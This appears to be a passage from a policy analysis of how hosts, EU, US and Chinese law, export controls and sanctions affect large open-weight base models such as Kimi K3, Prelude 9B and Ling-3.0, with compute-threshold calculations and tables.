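Public weights are of little use to people who cannot run them, so a catalogue might control access to the largest models in practice. Kimi K3 is a good test because it is so large. At 4 bits each, its 2.8 trillion weights take

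2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 TB

and the files on Hugging Face come to about 1.56 TB. This is far above Amazon's import limit. Holding the files takes 20 processors with 80 GB, which in practice means three machines of eight. Newer processors reduce the number of machines. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, so one machine with eight of them has room for K3 and some text in progress.

A well-funded company can therefore do without a catalogue listing, though this costs more and takes more work. Cloud companies have more control through the machines than through the catalogue, since they decide who gets scarce processors. They could use quotas to refuse a customer capacity without taking a position on any model.

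Hosts also compete with one another. The Manhattan Institute notes that specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks serve Chinese open models, as do Amazon and Microsoft. It cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025. By April 2026, Chinese laboratories accounted for more than 45% of its weekly volume. The figures suggest that developers readily use open models through hosts, but they exclude private use and do not show whose machines ran the models.

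The market for cloud infrastructure is more concentrated than the market for hosting models. In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that technical barriers and charges for moving data discouraged customers from switching. The CMA did not measure who hosts open models. But a specialist host may rent from a large cloud company, and some or all of Tinker's service runs on other companies' infrastructure, according to its terms. A customer who switches from a large catalogue to a small host may therefore still depend on one of the same suppliers.

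Size restricts fine-tuning much more than use. Full fine-tuning of K3 at 16 bytes per weight would need 44.8 TB, or 560 processors with 80 GB each. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, whose base weights are public, has 671 billion weights and would need about 10.7 TB, or 135 processors. Few universities or start-ups can assemble that many. LoRA needs less memory, but users still have to load the whole model across several machines and get the training software to work on them.

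Most teams that want to adapt a very large base model depend on a training service that offers it. Tinker offered DeepSeek-V3.1-Base in April and scheduled the model's retirement for June. The weights stayed public, but a small team that relied on Tinker would have had to find another service, build its own training system or settle for the 35-billion-parameter replacement.

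## Laws and export controls on published weights

Hosts can refuse to list or train a base model, but governments can impose duties on the developer that publishes it. The European Union regulates open models as products. The United States has state disclosure laws and briefly applied federal export controls to weights, while China has proposed export licences for its most powerful models. None of these regimes has a separate category for base models, so developers who publish one have to work out from general definitions which duties apply.

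### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. A base model can qualify even if it hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

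A model's provider is usually the developer that places it on the EU market, and offering a free download can count as doing so. Since 2 August 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation requirements, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights, along with information about the architecture and how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that permit only research or that exclude users above a certain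 size. Providers who charge for the model also lose the exemption. Prelude 9B's Apache 2.0 licence meets these conditions. Llama's licence does not, because of its limit of 700 million monthly users, and Kimi K3's probably doesn't either, because of its revenue limit for model hosts.

The exemption also does not apply to a model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models because of their abilities or reach. The provider must then test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models ends this last duty once anyone can download the weights, since protecting them from theft then makes little sense.

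The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main pretraining run as further development of the same model. A base checkpoint and the aligned version built on it therefore normally count as one model with one set of duties, which prevents a developer from avoiding the rules by calling its base model unfinished. But the EU AI Act doesn't require the developer to test the two versions separately, so a company could test only the aligned version and then publish both.

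### A worked example with nine billion weights

The Commission's thresholds count training operations, which developers can estimate as 6 × parameters × tokens. For a base model with 9 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ operations

The model's training compute is just over twice the level at which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose, and about 2.2% of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

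Suppose a university in Riga continues pretraining this model on 500 billion tokens of Latvian and related text, which takes another 2.7 × 10²² operations. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A third of 2.2 × 10²³ is about 7.2 × 10²², so the university stays well below the limit. If it did not know how much computation the original took, it would compare its own figure with a third of 10²³ instead, and would still be below the limit.

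| Threshold or training run | Operations | Tokens needed at 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The university's continued pretraining | 2.7 × 10²² | 500 billion |
| Limit for a modifier if the original's computation is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 620 billion |
| Limit for a modifier of this model | 7.2 × 10²² | 1.3 trillion |
| General-purpose model | 10²³ | 1.9 trillion |
| The original training run | 2.2 × 10²³ | 4 trillion |
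| Presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 185 trillion |

If the university trained on more than 1.3 trillion tokens, it would become a provider, but its duties would cover only its own changes. For example, it would have to summarise the Latvian text but could leave the original training data to the original developer. The limit rises with the amount of training the original model received. Prelude 9B has about the same number of parameters but trained on roughly ten trillion tokens, so a team could add more than three trillion before becoming a provider.

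This rule spares most people who adapt open models from paperwork they could not complete, since few know what was in the original training data. It works less well for identifying dangerous changes. Removing the refusals from an aligned model and fine-tuning a base model on a few thousand harmful examples both take almost no computation, so neither would make the person responsible a provider, however much harm the altered model could do. Other laws may still apply to that person.

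The 6ND estimate also leaves out some computation that the Commission counts, such as that used to generate synthetic training data, so a developer whose estimate falls just under a threshold would need a fuller account. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, the estimate counts only the active parameters. Ling-3.0-flash has 124 billion weights, but only 5.1 billion are active for each token, so it would have to train on more than 300 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations.

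### What changed in August 2026

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period includes many of the best-known open base models, such as Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and the first Kimi K2. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, nearly four times the threshold for systemic risk. Its base weights will have been publicly downloadable for three years by the time the Commission can enforce the duties for this model. Newer releases such as Ling-3.0 and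 Prelude 9B had no grace period.

The Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will, but does not require the Commission to approve the model before its release. This notice may come months before the developer publishes anything, and for an open model it is probably more useful than the power to order a recall.

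### Washington's brief control on weights

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration provisionally advised monitoring open weights rather than restricting them. The agency wanted officials to collect evidence about risks, judge it against set indicators, and act if the balance of risks and benefits changed.

The Commerce Department imposed the first American export control on model weights in January 2025, as part of its AI diffusion rule. Exporters would have needed a licence to send closed weights to most countries if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt because American export law generally does not apply to technology that its owner has published. The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open ones, since restricting their export would have achieved little.

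Under the control, a company that published the aligned weights of a powerful model but kept the base weights private might therefore have needed a licence only for the base weights. The company could have ended the control by publishing those too.

The department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, dates the rescission to that month. But a later American rule also revoked the diffusion arrangements, according to *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide to that rule by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, so the formal repeal may have taken until November 2026.

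The later rule concerns the computing power developers need to produce weights. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in data centres outside China. The department now requires suppliers to obtain a licence for certain advanced chips if a data centre outside the United States will give companies headquartered in China, or certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

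At 400 trillion operations a second each, 760 processors could train the 9-billion-parameter model from the European example in about eight days, but would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵ operations. The rule could therefore slow the training of the largest Chinese base models but have little effect on small ones, though companies can also use chips inside China. According to AnJie Broad, the rule is unclear about whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's customers combined, so companies have to argue the point from the facts of each case.

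### State laws and bills in Congress

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on a new model's intended uses and restrictions before or when they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

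SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use, modify or copy it, and a public download allows all three. The law requires disclosure but does not let the state refuse permission for a release. Few open base models are likely to be large enough for the law to cover them. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the largest Chinese training runs had used only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by October 2026.

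New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been a much more serious obstacle to publishing weights than a duty to describe the risk.

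These laws are hard to apply to a base checkpoint published after its aligned version. California's SB 53 requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model, but the base model existed before the modification. A cautious developer would report on it anyway, since it can produce text that the aligned version would refuse to write. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a base model could be just below the threshold and its aligned version above it.

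Congress may replace some of these rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill would require large frontier developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and to disclose the risks they had assessed before releasing a model. Companies that did not comply could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. As in California, "large" means annual revenue above $500 million, so a university or nonprofit could publish a powerful base model without these duties.

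After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan was reworking a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might proceed without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one and would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. But if a model's weights are published, an audit six months after release could find a fault that the developer could not repair in other people's copies.

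Another bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, is meant to promote American open models. A hostile editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, reports that the bill had advanced in Congress. The bill would encourage businesses to adopt qualifying open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. The editorial calls this a double standard, but does not claim that the bill would bar Americans from using Chinese weights.

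The federal government's voluntary safety reviews could supply evidence for such announcements, but MacCarthy reported that they apparently exclude open-weight models, including Chinese ones. The exclusion is hard to justify on practical grounds. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that American and British government testers had already used the public weights to analyse recent Chinese models, and rated their offensive cyber abilities as significantly behind. Announcements that covered only the aligned versions of such models could miss what a user could do with a published base checkpoint.

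### The threat of sanctions against Moonshot

In July 2026 the US administration was considering sanctions over an accusation that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denied the accusation. In mid-October, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, still described US sanctions on the Chinese AI industry as a possibility.

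The effect of any sanctions would depend on their legal form. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to the companies named on it. If the department listed Moonshot, American suppliers would need permission to sell it chips and some other technology, but an American who downloads K3 exports nothing to Moonshot. Financial sanctions from the Treasury could go further and forbid Americans to deal with the company. They would threaten the revenue-sharing agreements that K3's licence requires of large hosts, so Amazon would probably have to stop offering the model or find a way to offer it without paying Moonshot.

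A ban on downloading the weights would face another obstacle. Most American sanctions rest on an emergency-powers law, and Congress has barred presidents from using that law to regulate the import of "information or informational materials". In 2020 courts relied partly on this exception to block the government's first attempt to ban TikTok. Whether model weights count as informational material is untested.

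Sanctions would limit Moonshot's next model more than K3, whose weights are already public. Moonshot would find it harder to train a successor without American chips or income from American clouds. It might also have less reason to publish a base checkpoint, since it would gain little from American companies that built on it. Proving distillation would not change how dangerous K3 is, because the accusation concerns how Moonshot made the model.

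### Whether publishing weights is speech

Any American law that forbids publication may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that posting code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court applied a less demanding test because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

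Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, since nobody wrote them and people cannot read them. A researcher can reply that publishing them communicates scientific results. Courts would probably look at the reason for the restriction. A government that blocked a base model because tests showed it could help someone make a virus would have a stronger case than one that blocked it because it might write offensive political text. Requiring companies to test a model or report on it interferes less with publication than a ban, though they can challenge compelled disclosure too.

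### How China came to propose controls

Chinese companies had published some of the strongest open models without needing an export licence. Webster argues that the Chinese government could certainly have stopped them, so officials must have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open releases brought Chinese companies attention, investment and talent, and put pressure on American companies' prices. They also suited companies that lacked the chips to serve every user themselves.

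Webster doubted that officials feared dissidents would use open models to organise against the Communist Party, because the state already monitors the platforms that people would need to reach a large audience. He thought a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests was more likely to change the policy. In a speech on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

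*Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from CNAS, an American security think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. One option was to bar the companies from releasing those models publicly.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control catalogue. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) invited comments until 15 November. Companies may not export technologies that the catalogue prohibits, and they need a licence to export those it restricts. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (JT&N) counts six prohibitions and 17 restrictions among the proposed AI entries.

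The catalogue has existed since 2001. China added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business to an American company. ChinaTalk sees both commercial and security motives in the new draft, with the entries on leading models and chip design mainly protecting intellectual property and those on hacking and sensitive training data mainly protecting the state.

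### Three ways to reach the Chinese threshold

The draft would restrict the "core technology" of a large model that meets any one of three tests, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) by the American law firm Akin.

| Test | Threshold | Which models meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | At least 10²⁶ operations in training | No released Chinese model, on Epoch AI's estimates to October 2026 |
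| Size | At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Rank | Among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export | Depends on the ranking |

The size test makes up for a weakness in the computation test. Chinese developers are short of chips, so many build mixture-of-experts models, which can be more capable than a count of operations suggests. However, developers can manipulate a parameter count more easily, for instance by stopping at 1.9 trillion. More models will probably reach the threshold anyway. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

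The rank test is the least predictable. ChinaTalk reports that it would draw on public evaluations from unnamed major testing organisations and large platforms, in China or abroad. The measures include overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and number of calls to the model. Rankings often disagree, and a cheap, popular model could reach the top ten by usage without being especially capable. The ranking applies at the time of export, so a developer might also avoid the restriction by waiting until other models overtake its own.

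Two further entries depend on the training data and can apply to a model of any size. The first bans the export of models that are trained on "core data" and provided as a service. China classes data as core if its exposure could do especially serious harm to the country. The second requires a licence to export models that are trained on "important data", a lower class, and provided as a service. JT&N explains that the second entry has exceptions for important data that anyone may lawfully obtain and for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, subject to further safeguards. Under these entries, a company could need a licence to export a model's weights even if the training data never leaves China.

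### Base checkpoints under the Chinese draft

The draft comes closer than European or American law to addressing base models, because it covers unfinished as well as finished versions of a model. Its definition of "core technology" includes weights, key checkpoints, source code, architecture designs, and methods for improving training and speeding up use. A base model saved at the end of pretraining would very probably be a key checkpoint. If a model met one of the tests, the restriction could cover several files like those Ant published for Ling-3.0.

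The rank test might work differently for the base and aligned versions of a model. Public rankings mostly compare aligned models, so a base checkpoint published first would not yet have a rank of its own. If the developer published the aligned model first and it entered the top ten, the base checkpoint would count as part of a leading model's core technology. A developer might therefore need a licence for the base model only because it had released the aligned model earlier, as Ant did with both its Ling-3.0 models. The ministries have not said how they would deal with this.

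The draft excludes technology that is already public, for example through open-source release or an academic paper, so K3's published weights should stay outside the controls. If Moonshot has a separate, unpublished base checkpoint of K3, the exclusion would not obviously cover it, and K3 is large enough to meet the size test. Moonshot could then need a licence to publish the base model even though anyone can download the aligned one. ChinaTalk points out that the exclusion gives companies a reason to hurry to release large models before the rules become final.

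### Which routes abroad would stay open

In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), MOFCOM's spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who sends prompts to a server in China receives only the model's answers, while one who receives the weights can run and alter the model without the developer. The table shows how the draft would treat a restricted model in each case.

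| Route | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use the model through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| A light version runs on the customer's device | Outside the controls |
| The developer installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Controlled, but an automatic licence may be available |
| The developer gives the weights to a foreign customer | Controlled, with an ordinary licence |
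| The developer publishes the weights | Controlled, but an automatic licence may be available |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |

JT&N explains that a company delivering weights is not exempt just because it keeps the intellectual property, since licensing technology can be an export even if ownership stays in China. The firm also warns companies not to assume that any model labelled "on-device" qualifies as a light version, since the ministry has not defined the term in detail.

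If the final rules follow the draft, a Chinese company could find it easier to publish weights to the whole world than to sell them privately to one foreign bank. Suppose Moonshot finishes a successor to K3 with 4 trillion parameters. Moonshot would probably need an ordinary licence to supply the unpublished model to Amazon, because Amazon's data centres are not Moonshot's own cloud. If Moonshot instead obtained an automatic licence and published the weights, Amazon could download them like anyone else. This fits a policy of protecting trade secrets while encouraging open source, but it would make little sense if the only aim were to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

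The automatic licence covers only restricted technology. A model trained on core data would be prohibited, so its developer could not use the licence to publish it. Nor could a developer publish AI technology for generating malicious code if it met the draft's thresholds. A base model that had learned enough about hacking could fall under that entry, but the entry covers only technology able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, so the ability to write a virus would not be enough by itself.

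### What an automatic licence might involve

MOFCOM has said that automatic licensing would essentially let companies export as soon as they report. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out that China has no established procedure of this kind for technology. China has used automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, which usually take ten working days. A similar wait would hardly matter to a developer that plans its releases months ahead, but developers would find it harder to answer a user's request as quickly as Ant did with the Ling-3.0 base models.

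Colville expects open releases to continue, with the ministries mainly monitoring them. But he thinks the system would also let officials delay or block particular releases later. His example is DeepInfer, software for running models efficiently that DeepSeek published four days after the announcement. It speeds up DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then the most used model on OpenRouter. If officials treated OpenRouter's figures as a ranking, DeepInfer could count as the core technology of a leading model, even though it is not a model itself.

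Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports that were under way on 16 October. MOFCOM asks for the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected value. These questions suit a contract with one customer better than a public download, whose recipients nobody knows in advance. ChinaTalk notes that the form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open-source releases.

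The requirement does not seem to have stopped releases so far. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and completed open-source releases and licensing abroad. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, as ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* points out, so it had reason to present the rules as harmless. The account did not say how long registration took or which files the companies had released.

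### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 15 November, and there was no sign of a final catalogue by early December. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) reported that the consultation had ended but still described the measures as proposals. On 1 December, *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), from the South Korean law firm Yulchon, stated that the ministries would decide the final scope after the consultation. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also treated the changes as a proposal.

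The registration requirement remains in force until the revised catalogue takes effect. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (CCTV News, 2026), the ministry's spokesperson promised to adjust the catalogue as technology develops and to remove technologies that are no longer advanced. Such adjustments matter for fixed thresholds because a 2-trillion-parameter model may be exceptional in 2026 and ordinary in 2028. Without them, the ministry would have to process licences for models of little strategic value.

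### What a government can do once people have copies

The EU can order a provider to recall a model, but neither the provider nor the Commission can find every copy of a published base model. A fine may deter other developers if the Commission can collect it, which is harder when the developer has no staff or assets in the EU. The open-source exemption also removes the duty to appoint a representative there.

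American export law has the least influence once weights are published, because publication generally takes them outside its scope. State attorneys general can still sue a developer that failed to make required disclosures, and prosecutors can pursue people who use a model to commit crimes. Federal sanctions can cut off payments and services to a foreign developer. Cloud companies can stop hosting a model if the government requires it, but people could keep running the weights privately.

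China can still punish a company that publishes restricted weights without permission, and the company's managers and main offices are usually within its reach. The exclusion for public technology leaves it unclear whether Chinese companies could supply a restricted base checkpoint to customers abroad after somebody leaked it. The technology would be public in practice, but the draft mentions open-source release and academic publication as ways of entering the public domain, not theft. Foreign users who already had the files would be largely beyond the ministry's control.

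Governments have more options before weights are published than after. American chip controls can slow a training run, and the EU's notification duty can alert regulators before a very large model is finished. Developers in California must publish their disclosures by the time of release. China's proposed licence would let officials refuse permission at the last point when refusal could still keep the weights private. If the licence were automatic, officials would lose most of that power unless they could suspend it for a particular model. They would also need to know which checkpoint they were approving and what it could do after fine-tuning.
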